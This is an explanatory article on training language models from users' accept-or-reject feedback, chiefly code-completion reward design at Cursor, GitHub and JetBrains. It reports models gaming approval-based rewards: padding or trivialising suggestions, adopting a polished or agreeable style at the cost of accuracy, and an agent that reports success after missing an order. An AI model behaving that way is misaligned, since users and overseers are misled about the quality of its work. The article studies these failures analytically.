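# Learning from accept-or-reject user feedback: credit assignment and reward hacking

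## What accept-or-reject feedback is and how a model learns from reward

Accept-or-reject feedback records, as a yes or no, whether a user approved of a single output from an AI system. For example, a programmer keeps or ignores a code suggestion, or a reader presses thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer. Companies use these records to measure their products, and some also use them to train the products' language models. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with higher numbers.

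### One suggestion and its verdict

Suppose a programmer is writing a Python function that returns the average of a list of prices. After the first line, a coding assistant suggests `return sum(prices) / len(prices)` in grey text. The programmer can press Tab to insert the suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it. The product logs the choice. This log entry is a *user signal*, a record of how a user reacted to one model output.

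A language model writes such a line one *token* at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. If this line has twelve tokens, counting the indentation and the line break, its probability is the product of their twelve probabilities. With a probability of 87.5% for each token, the line would have a probability of about 20%. Twelve tokens is a realistic length, as *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), which covers an assistant for writing IT automation scripts, gives an average of 20.1 tokens per suggestion. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context, which here is the code around the cursor.

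A *reward* is a number assigned to each output, and training tries to raise its average. The simplest reward is 1 if the programmer accepts the output and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is everything the model produces between the start of a task and the verdict on it. The episode in this example is twelve tokens long, but it can be far longer for a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits a whole project before anyone looks at the result.

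### From a reward to a changed probability

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because an acceptance is more informative where programmers rarely accept suggestions than where they accept almost anything. Most methods therefore subtract a *baseline*, the reward expected in that context, and use the difference, called the *advantage*, to score the output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a positive score changes the model's parameters to make the output more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

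To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the model can offer only two suggestions. It offers A, the one-line average, with a probability of 20%, and B, the start of a longer loop that adds up the prices one by one, with a probability of 80%. Programmers would accept A 70% of the time and B 20% of the time, but the model receives only the individual verdicts, not these rates. The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30, which serves as the baseline. An accepted suggestion then has an advantage of 1 − 0.30 = +0.70, and an ignored one has an advantage of 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. The table applies a standard update with a small step size (0.1) to each of the four possible outcomes.

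| Suggestion and verdict | Times in 100 | Advantage | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 14 | +0.70 | 21.9% |
| A, ignored | 6 | −0.30 | 19.2% |
| B, accepted | 16 | +0.70 | 19.6% |
| B, ignored | 64 | −0.30 | 20.2% |

Averaged over the four cases, the probability of A rises from 20% to about 20.3%. The model moves slowly towards the suggestion that programmers prefer. In 22 cases out of 100 the update goes the wrong way, because someone ignored the better suggestion or accepted the worse one, so the trend is visible only over a large number of verdicts. The same is true in practice. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training a coding agent on its users' reactions, and say that the objective is noisy and needs large batches of data.

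As Lambert explains, a baseline reduces the variance of the updates, so the trend emerges from fewer examples. It does not change the average drift. Without a baseline, ignored suggestions would have a reward of 0 and change nothing, and accepted ones would cause larger updates, but the average drift in the example would still be about 0.3 percentage points.

The table holds only for a model that shows A a fifth of the time. After many updates the model might show A half the time, but four-fifths of the old log would still be about B, so the log would no longer match the model's behavior. *On-policy data* comes from the same version of the model that is being updated. The simplest update methods are correct only for such data. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company Cursor therefore gives users new versions of its code-suggestion model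 throughout the day. Other methods reweight slightly stale data to correct for the mismatch. Reweighting can't help with a suggestion the old model never showed, because no user ever accepted or ignored it.

### What a yes or a no leaves out

Users who reject an answer don't supply the right one, and they may accept an answer because it is good enough at that moment, even if a better one was available. Developers can get this missing information from other kinds of training signal, but each has drawbacks.

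A *demonstration* is an example of good output for the model to imitate. For the averaging function, it would be the finished code. Every token would be a target, so the model could learn the right line without first having to generate it. Training usually starts with demonstrations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Demonstrations lack bad examples, which caused problems when GitHub trained a model to predict a programmer's next edit. The first training set consisted of code changes that programmers had submitted for review. These showed finished work and included almost no cases where the code should be left alone, and the resulting model did worse than one without the extra training.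 Recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked much better. Even so, GitHub found that imitation could teach the model what a good edit looks like but not, explicitly, what makes an edit bad, and it added reinforcement learning with another model as the grader. A rejected suggestion gives direct evidence of bad output, but not the reason for the rejection.

*Pairwise preferences* come from annotators, usually paid, who read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Because the request and the reader are the same for both answers, the choice isolates the difference between them. A single yes or no also depends on factors other than the output's quality, such as how hard the request was, whether the programmer was in a hurry, and whether this user ever presses the thumbs buttons. A baseline removes the part of this that the context predicts, and the rest stays in the data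 as noise. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on users' reactions. They acknowledge that these reactions lack the richness and control of curated pairs, but argue that annotators follow written guidelines and their judgments may not match what everyday users care about.

An *automatic check* tests the output without relying on a person's opinion. For code, this is typically a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and compare the results with known correct ones. A decent test suite would call the averaging function with an empty list and find that the suggested line crashes because it divides by zero. A programmer who pressed Tab after a half-second glance may well have missed that. An automatic check can also grade hundreds of attempts at the same task, whereas a user normally sees one. Cursor's *Introducing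 Composer 2.5* describes a way to create tasks with automatic checks in bulk by deleting features from working codebases, having the model rebuild them, and using the existing tests as the reward. However, tests exist for only some code and very little conversation, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* cautions that code that passes them is not always the code developers prefer.

Some user behaviour, such as editing, fits more than one of these categories. When a user rewrites part of an output, the new text can serve as a demonstration, the pair of old and new text as a preference, and the amount of rewriting as a negative reward. Recording the edit only as "kept" or "deleted" loses much of this information. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses algorithms that learn from edits as preferences, as supervision and as reward. It finds that none is always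 best, and gets its best results in two domains by combining them.

### The signals products record

*Explicit* signals are ratings that users give deliberately. *Implicit* signals are ratings that the company infers from things users do for other reasons, such as a programmer pressing Tab because they want the code.

| What the product observes | Kind | Read as yes | Read as no |
|---|---|---|---|
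| Rating buttons | Explicit | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
| Emoji reaction to a message | Explicit | Heart | No heart |
| Response to a code suggestion | Implicit | Tab key | Escape key, or typing on |
| Fate of an edit | Implicit | Still in the code later | Deleted |
| Next message in a chat | Implicit | Thanks, or a next step | Complaint, or the same request again |
| Continued use | Implicit | Carries on, returns the next day | Leaves |

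A recorded "no" is less reliable than a recorded "yes". Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on only about 0.1% of its messages, so a missing heart is hardly a rating at all. Code editors have a similar problem when users don't respond to a suggestion. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) studied the completion feature in JetBrains' programming tools, where users accept about 31% of the suggestions they are shown, a share called the *accept rate*. For training, the researchers count all other suggestions as negative. But they also track a separate cancel rate, which covers only the cases in which the user pressed Escape, clicked elsewhere or moved the cursor, because they consider these actions more likely to indicate annoyance than simply continuing to type.

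It also matters when acceptance is measured. The Ansible assistant's developers preferred to measure "strong acceptance", which counts a suggestion only if the user accepts it and doesn't then delete it. They reported a strong acceptance rate of 49.1%.

Follow-up messages carry the most information of any signal in the table because they often contain the user's reason. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a one-word answer, gets a longer one, and replies "I said YES or NO only." A log that records this reply only as a rejection loses the instruction for fixing the answer. It is unclear how much this loss matters. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether a model improves when it is trained on the content of such replies and not just on whether they were positive or negative. Training on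 the content helped on short, human-written test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Companies want all these signals partly because they are a by-product of use, so an additional verdict costs almost nothing, while an additional annotator's judgment costs wages. The signals are also plentiful. Cursor's suggestion model alone handles over 400 million requests a day. Implicit signals don't interrupt the user, which is why Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in chat logs instead of asking for it. The signals also come from the people the product serves, working on their own problems. Jackson and colleagues, writing about the coding agent Composer, argue that a company can faithfully simulate the computer on which an agent runs its commands, but that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate, and that training on real users removes the error a simulated user would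 introduce.

### One verdict covers many decisions

Suppose the programmer ignores the suggested line because the list is called `costs`, not `prices`. Ten of the twelve tokens were fine, but the simpler training methods learn only that the line was rejected. They give every token in the output the same advantage, as Lambert notes, so the update lowers the probability of `return` and the division sign along with that of the wrong name. An acceptance likewise raises the probability of every token. If the twelve tokens shared the increase equally, the rise from 20% to 21.9% in the table would mean that each token's probability rose from 87.5% to about 88.1%, whether or not that token affected the programmer's decision.

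*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which tokens, steps or turns of an episode caused its reward. It is a minor problem for a single line of code, because with enough data most of it averages out, since the wrong name leads to rejections and the division sign does not. It is harder in long episodes. Cursor reports training episodes that span hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one failed command among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For agents that act over many turns, *How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the problem into how much of the final outcome each action deserves and how to divide that share among the action's tokens.

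### Approval is not benefit

Accept-or-reject feedback can also be wrong about whether a suggestion was good, and more data does not fix this. Suppose the programmer accepts the averaging line, and a month later the program crashes on an empty list. The log still records the line as accepted. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) points out that a rejected suggestion can still help, for example by reminding a programmer of a function's name while getting its arguments wrong.

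Some of these mismatches are systematic, so training on approval moves the model steadily in the wrong direction, whereas random mismatches would only slow learning. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that focusing heavily on that number could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept and save little work. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. In chat, user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, although OpenAI found thumbs-down data often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

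An accept rate can reflect how productive users feel, but not how productive they are. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier work in which acceptance correlated strongly with programmers' sense of their own productivity. That feeling matters to people, so there is a reasonable case for trusting their decisions. But the paper also cites evaluations in which experienced developers using AI tools felt about 20% more productive and were about 20% less productive. Those figures concern earlier tools and may no longer describe current ones, but they show that users can misjudge their own productivity.

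The gap between user approval and actual success is widest when users cannot see the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the day's attempts that a separate model, the judge, had labeled successful based on the user's reaction. In one set of experiments, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent was supposed to carry out their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

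## Turning a user's reaction into a reward number

Developers write the rules that turn a code editor's logged events into one reward per suggestion. These rules determine what reward a suggestion gets when the user neither accepts nor rejects it, and how many rejections cancel out one acceptance.

### From event to verdict

A verdict means little if the user never saw the suggestion. Long suggestions can take a few seconds to generate, and *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), which covers Meta's internal coding assistant, notes that the user may press another key before one appears. An earlier paper on the same assistant, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), reports a 22% accept rate among suggestions shown for at least 750 milliseconds. *Diff Diffusion* (2026), which tests an edit-prediction model in a working editor, also excludes rejected suggestions that were shown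 too briefly.

The next step is to classify what the user did. Microsoft's editor VS Code can report three outcomes to the extension that supplied a suggestion. "Accepted" and "Rejected" both require an explicit action. "Ignored" covers the rest, with a flag for whether the user's typing disagreed with the suggestion. The flag distinguishes someone who types out the suggested line by hand from someone who writes something else.

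The system needs a time limit to decide when a user's inaction counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the training setup of Cursor's code-suggestion model, Cursor Tab. The developers modified an open-source plugin to report a rejection if the user makes another edit or hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer studies a twenty-line suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it, the plugin has already reported a rejection, so a short limit penalizes long suggestions more. The team had too few real users to test the rule, so the published experiment used another language model's scores as the reward.

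Companies also disagree about how to score an ignored suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) analysed GitHub Copilot logs and treated continued typing as a rejection. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts dismissed and ignored suggestions separately. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a compromise for training a display filter, in which explicit acceptances and cancellations get extra weight and an accepted suggestion counts for less the more the user then changes it.

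The choice has a large effect. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions, dismiss 10 with the Escape key and type past 40, and the other 20 disappear in under half a second.

| Rule | Suggestions counted | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything not accepted is a rejection | 100 | 30% |
| Leave out the very brief displays | 80 | 37.5% |
| Count only explicit dismissals as rejections | 40 | 75% |

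Published accept rates are therefore hard to compare across products. A training target of 25%, for example, is strict under the first rule and very lax under the third.

A programmer may explicitly reject a suggestion because it is bad or because they don't want any suggestion at that moment. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* tries to separate these causes when training a model to decide when to offer help. The paper counts every suggestion the programmer requested with a keyboard shortcut as wanted, even if the programmer then rejected it.

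The interface can also affect how often users dismiss suggestions. In GitHub's 2026 tests, an ignored suggestion could reappear in a different visual form. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that preventing this cut explicit dismissals per user by 22.4% without any change to the model, so a reward based on dismissals would have improved anyway.

### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

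If an acceptance earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model has no reason to stay silent. A suggestion with a 2% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.02, which is still better than nothing. Jackson and colleagues, describing Cursor Tab, solve this by charging for rejections. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

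0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. The same construction works for any threshold *t*. An acceptance earns 1 − *t*, a rejection earns −*t*, and the expected reward is

(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*.

The model can choose to show nothing, which always earns a reward of 0. In contexts where users would accept 10% of its suggestions, showing one earns −0.15 on average, so training makes the model more likely to show nothing. Where they would accept 60%, showing one earns +0.35 on average, so training makes the model less likely to show nothing. The model never has to state its estimate of *p*. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal representation of *p*, or at least of whether *p* exceeds 25%, but they leave that to the training process. If a programmer could plausibly do any of ten things next, each guess has a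 low *p* however skilled the model is, and showing nothing is the best response.

The threshold *t* determines how many rejections one acceptance offsets, which is three at *t* = 0.25 and nine at *t* = 0.10.

Mozannar and colleagues show that a principled threshold would depend on the time a programmer needs to check a suggestion (*V*), to write the code by hand (*W*), and to fix the suggestion after accepting it (*E*). If *p* is the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion, the code takes *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average with a suggestion and *W* without one. The suggestion therefore saves time when *p* is greater than *V* / (*W* − *E*). With invented times of 2 seconds for checking, 12 for writing and 4 for fixing, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. Any time spent waiting for the suggestion to appear adds to *V*.

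In practice, nobody knows these times for a particular suggestion. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, and they expected writing and editing times to be even harder to predict, so they used a fixed cut-off for the chance of acceptance instead. This simplification is reasonable, but it ignores how much the times vary between suggestions. A suggestion that takes a moment to read and saves a minute of typing is worth showing at a much lower chance of acceptance than one that takes a minute to check.

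A second weakness is that users can't accept or reject a suggestion that never appears. If a model has stopped making suggestions in some context, it must still make one there occasionally so that training can correct itself. JetBrains has had the same problem with its filters. De Moor and colleagues report that they have to switch off the existing filter to collect unbiased data for a new one, and that this harms the product enough to limit the size of the training set.

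GitHub avoids the problem by having a language model grade responses that contain no edit. The training method in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* uses separate grading instructions for these responses and a pass mark of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for responses with an edit. The team found that models did better with real users when the grading was lenient towards no-edit responses in ambiguous cases. The drawback is that this method uses the grader's opinion in place of the user's.

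### Hiding suggestions with a separate model

Developers can also leave the suggestion model unchanged and train a second, smaller model to decide when to display its output. Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension in 2022 and described one such filter in *copilot internals*. It was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raised the score and a closing one lowered it, presumably because code after a closing bracket is more likely to be finished. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion. GitHub's training target is not known, though Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance of acceptance.

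Mozannar and colleagues built a more elaborate version using 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. The first model uses only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, so the system can skip generating a suggestion. If the first model's prediction is too uncertain, a second model also uses the suggestion itself. On past data, the two models could hide 25% of the suggestions, about 95% of which users had rejected.

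A more aggressive setting shows the danger. It hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which users had rejected 91.3%. That sounds accurate, but it means that out of every 100 suggestions the filter hid about 5 that users had accepted. Users had accepted only 22.5 in 100 to begin with, so a fifth of the useful suggestions would disappear while the accept rate rose to about 38%. (The paper gives 45.6% and calls it a likely overestimate. Its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

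Live tests at JetBrains have not settled whether a filter that raises the accept rate also reduces the share of code written by completion. JetBrains reported in 2025 that its filter raised the accept rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the share of code written by completion held steady. In later tests by de Moor and colleagues, filters for three languages raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%, but that share fell by 10% to 14%. The falls were not statistically significant, but with only 62 to 151 users in each group, the tests could easily have missed a real loss.

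A filter may also learn more about the user than about the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), the most important predictors included the editor version and the developer's past accept rate.

JetBrains' filter takes up 2.5 megabytes and runs on the user's machine in one or two milliseconds. A company can also change a filter's threshold without retraining anything. But Cursor chose to change the suggestion model itself, because a trained model may offer a better suggestion where a filter can only hide a bad one.

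Whether reinforcement learning improves decisions about timing is less clear. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tested it on ordinary messages with a simulated user who accepted every correct suggestion and made no typing errors. They found no evidence that it made typing faster than a fixed confidence threshold. But their system chose among the outputs of an unchanged language model, so the experiment tests only the decision to display a suggestion, not Cursor's main advantage.

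### What changed in Cursor Tab

Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and both models received the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain was in fewer rejections. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, users would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487. Programmers would get about the same amount of help with about 30% fewer unwanted interruptions, a substantial improvement at over 400 million requests a day.

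GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 releases of the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The last column is the product of the two changes, again assuming equal traffic.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
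| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's May and November releases look much like Cursor's, but their rewards came from GitHub's grading model, not from users. GitHub also added training examples where the right response was no edit, and adjusted its thresholds for making suggestions. Cursor's result is good evidence that a threshold reward can train a model to hold back suggestions, but weaker evidence that this requires live user feedback, especially as Cursor compared the new model only with its predecessor.

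### Why size has to count

The threshold reward still has a serious flaw because it gives every accepted suggestion the same reward, regardless of length. Suppose the model can offer either a two-character suggestion, such as a closing bracket and a colon, that users accept 90% of the time, or a 300-character function body that they accept 40% of the time. With *t* = 0.25, the expected reward is 0.65 for the first and only 0.15 for the second, so training would favour the trivial one. Multiplying each reward by the number of characters reverses the order, giving 1.3 for the short suggestion and 45 for the long one.

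Mozannar and colleagues looked for this bias in a model trained to predict acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off after every token, and identified the fragment the model rated highest. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the highest-rated fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and was a single token in at least 40. The bias may come partly from Copilot, since the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected for display. Long suggestions can be very useful, though. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* found that multi-line suggestions at Meta made up 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters that users accepted.

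Cursor's real reward accounts for a suggestion's size and for the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make further suggestions, but the company hasn't published the formula. Chitnis and colleagues published one for message text. For a suggestion of *L* characters, an acceptance earns (1 − α)*L* − β, a rejection earns −α*L* − β, and showing nothing earns 0. Here α is the time it takes to read one character and β is the fixed time it takes to glance at the suggestion, both measured relative to the time it takes to type a character. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward is *L*(*p* − α) − β, so a suggestion is worth showing when *p* exceeds α + β/*L*. This threshold is higher for short suggestions because they save less typing to make up for the glance. With the paper's default values, it is about 13% for two characters and 8% for 300.

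Their own user study casts doubt on these penalties. For nine people typing short sentences, looking at a suggestion took about 10 milliseconds if it matched what they meant to type and 50 if it didn't, regardless of length. If only speed mattered, the system should suggest almost constantly. The researchers concluded that the goal should also include satisfaction and convenience, so somebody has to choose the penalty for an interruption and can't simply measure it. Checking code surely takes longer than recognising a word, so a penalty for length may still be right for programming.

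Rewarding a model for each accepted character creates the opposite incentive, to pad completions. GitHub acknowledges that an early Copilot model trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions full of comments. One safeguard is to count only the text that users keep. The 2022 extension that Thakkar examined checked accepted suggestions at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes, and counted a suggestion as still present if the user had changed less than about half of its words. GitHub now uses a similar measure, *accepted and retained characters*. A new completion model raised it by 20% and the accept rate by 12%.

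*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* measures characters retained at 30 seconds and at 5 minutes. When GitHub also used its edit-prediction model for ordinary completion, accepted suggestions fell by 22% and characters retained at 30 seconds fell by 19%. The team suspected that users were accepting a promising start, then rewriting it because the rest was missing. It added another grader that fails incomplete code, such as a function's first line without its body. The retrained model, together with changes to the editor, caused no statistically significant loss of retained characters compared with the old pair of models.

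Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, preferred *characters per opportunity*, the average number of accepted characters for each moment at which the assistant could have made a suggestion. Writing for the company in *The Golden Metrics*, Nick argues that a product can inflate its accept rate by attempting only easy suggestions, but that characters per opportunity cannot be gamed. He is right about accept rate, but a product can also raise characters per opportunity by padding its suggestions, if users accept the padding, and rejected suggestions don't lower the score. Cursor's new Tab model would score about the same as the old one if the average length of accepted suggestions stayed the same, even though it interrupts programmers far less often.

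## What a user's reaction reveals about the quality of the answer

The reward rules above treat an acceptance as evidence of a good suggestion. Users do tend to accept good output more often than bad, but they sometimes accept bad output or reject good output.

### Why users approve bad answers and reject good ones

Some programmers accept a suggestion to try it out or rework it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed accepted completions through 53,600 later versions of the code, written by about 1,100 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the whole completion. The dataset includes only completions whose later edits the researchers could trace, so these figures may well be lower for all acceptances.

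Users also approve answers without checking them. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of when automated evaluations of AI agents go wrong, includes a maths problem in which 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. An AI tutor correctly works out that one player makes 30 passes, then gives the total as 165. The student was satisfied, though multiplying 30 by 11 would have shown that the answer is 330.

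In other cases the user has no way to check the answer. In the same study, a simulated customer asked a shop's agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent missed one order but reported success. Human raters still gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction, because it contained no sign of the omission. People may also thank an assistant out of politeness, or approve of an answer because it flatters them.

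Users also reject good answers for ordinary reasons. A user may ask for a pasta recipe, receive a good one, and then say it should have been vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used a language model to sort complaints found in real chats, and only 47.9% of the complaints would have applied to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected one person's needs or taste.

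Users also tend to dislike honest refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) finds that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy and may also reflect how much people value a definite answer. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but did not fully make up for the satisfaction lost by refusing. Training a model on user satisfaction would therefore give it some incentive to guess.

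### When mistakes are harmless and when they are not

A simple model separates harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Suppose a share *q* of the answers is good. Users approve a bad answer with probability *a* and reject a good one with probability *b*. The expected accept rate is

(1 − *b*)*q* + *a*(1 − *q*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*.

If *a* and *b* are constant and add up to less than 1, the accept rate rises whenever quality rises, so the policy with the highest accept rate also gives the most good answers, however careless the users are. This holds even if users are more lenient about some questions than others, as long as they apply the same standard to all possible answers to the same question.

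Learning is slower when users make mistakes at constant rates. If they approve a fraction *a* = 0.1 of bad answers and reject a fraction *b* = 0.4 of good ones, the accept rate is 0.1 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the fraction of answers that are good. Raising *q* by ten percentage points then raises approval by only five, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many verdicts. If *a* + *b* equals 1, approval carries no information about quality. If the sum exceeds 1, training on approval makes the model worse.

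Models that can choose to show nothing are an exception, because users' mistakes don't affect the fixed reward for showing nothing. With the 25% threshold from the previous section, a suggestion would be worth showing to these users only if its chance of being good exceeded 30%. If they instead accepted 30% of bad suggestions, even a model that was always wrong would earn more by making suggestions than by showing nothing.

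The more serious problem arises when *a* depends on how an answer is written. Suppose a model can write in two styles, and users reject 40% of good answers in each.

| Style | Good answers | Bad answers approved | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Polished | 40% | 30% | 42% |

Training favours the polished style, which raises approval by seven points and lowers quality by ten. Collecting more data makes this outcome more certain.

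Experimental evidence suggests that approval depends on an assistant's manner. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement and two to be agreeable to different degrees, and left the fourth unmodified. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one. Yet people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified one.

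In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. These results show that changing a model's manner can move ratings by more than half a point. They don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree. The effect also seems to have a limit, since neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one.

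### How many approved attempts are real successes

Some training methods discard rejected attempts and have the model imitate the approved ones, so what the model learns is only as good as the attempts users approve. Suppose users approve 60% of successes and 10% of failures. The table shows what they would approve out of 100 attempts by a better and a worse model.

| Successful attempts | Approved successes | Approved failures | Real successes among approved attempts |
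|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 40% |

Users are equally good at telling successes from failures in both rows, but the weaker model fails much more often, so most of the attempts they thank it for are failures. Imitating the thanked attempts should still help the weaker model on average, because 40% of them are successes, compared with 10% of all its attempts. But a model that learns from only a handful of attempts can still be harmed, because one or two thanked failures can make up most of its training data.

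### Models that learn from their users overnight

Kongsilp tested this kind of learning in 127 simulated "lives", each lasting between 14 days and a year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted, and a judge chose which attempts the model would train on that night.

Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. Regular tests on 50 unseen requests scored how well the purchases matched, from 0 to 100. The models initially scored about 13. The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained, with five runs planned for each.

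| Judge | Basis for its decision | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The verdict the simulated user meant to give | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. Without access to the user's words, they averaged 55 on day 7 and about half that a week later. Kongsilp also tracked five self-judging models for a year with access to the user's words. They peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

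The stated verdict is an idealised signal, because no real system can interpret users' reactions without error. It supplied between zero and seven lessons per run in two weeks, none of them failures. A few correct lessons were still enough for three of the five models to reach scores of 54 to 61.

Kongsilp then trained a separate small model to interpret the user's reactions. It received the request and the reaction but not the purchase, and it stayed fixed during a run. The first version averaged 39.7 on day 14 with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. The next experiment used more realistic users, who sometimes settled for a poor result, moved on without comment, or gave up politely.

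A second version of the reader failed badly with these users. Three of its five runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night, when each had learned from one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up and the reader scored the reply as a success. In one of these conversations, the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this the highest possible score. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, so no run scored near the average of 22.5.

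The third version scores a reaction only after checking that it is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions from the earlier runs, this check cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night, which brought the average of the five runs down to 45.1.

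The four good runs then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. No more than 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp could not establish the cause. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, although models in the earlier experiments had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Limiting a model trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day would test this explanation.

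Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. This overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures left to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models start at about the same level. Seven of the 20 models trained by a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

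The shopping task makes these collapses look more general than they are. Before training, the models bought something in 19% of the tests. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they did so in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The models had therefore mostly learned to complete a purchase, and a collapsed model had mostly stopped buying. A few examples may be enough to teach or erase such a simple habit, but not a broader skill.

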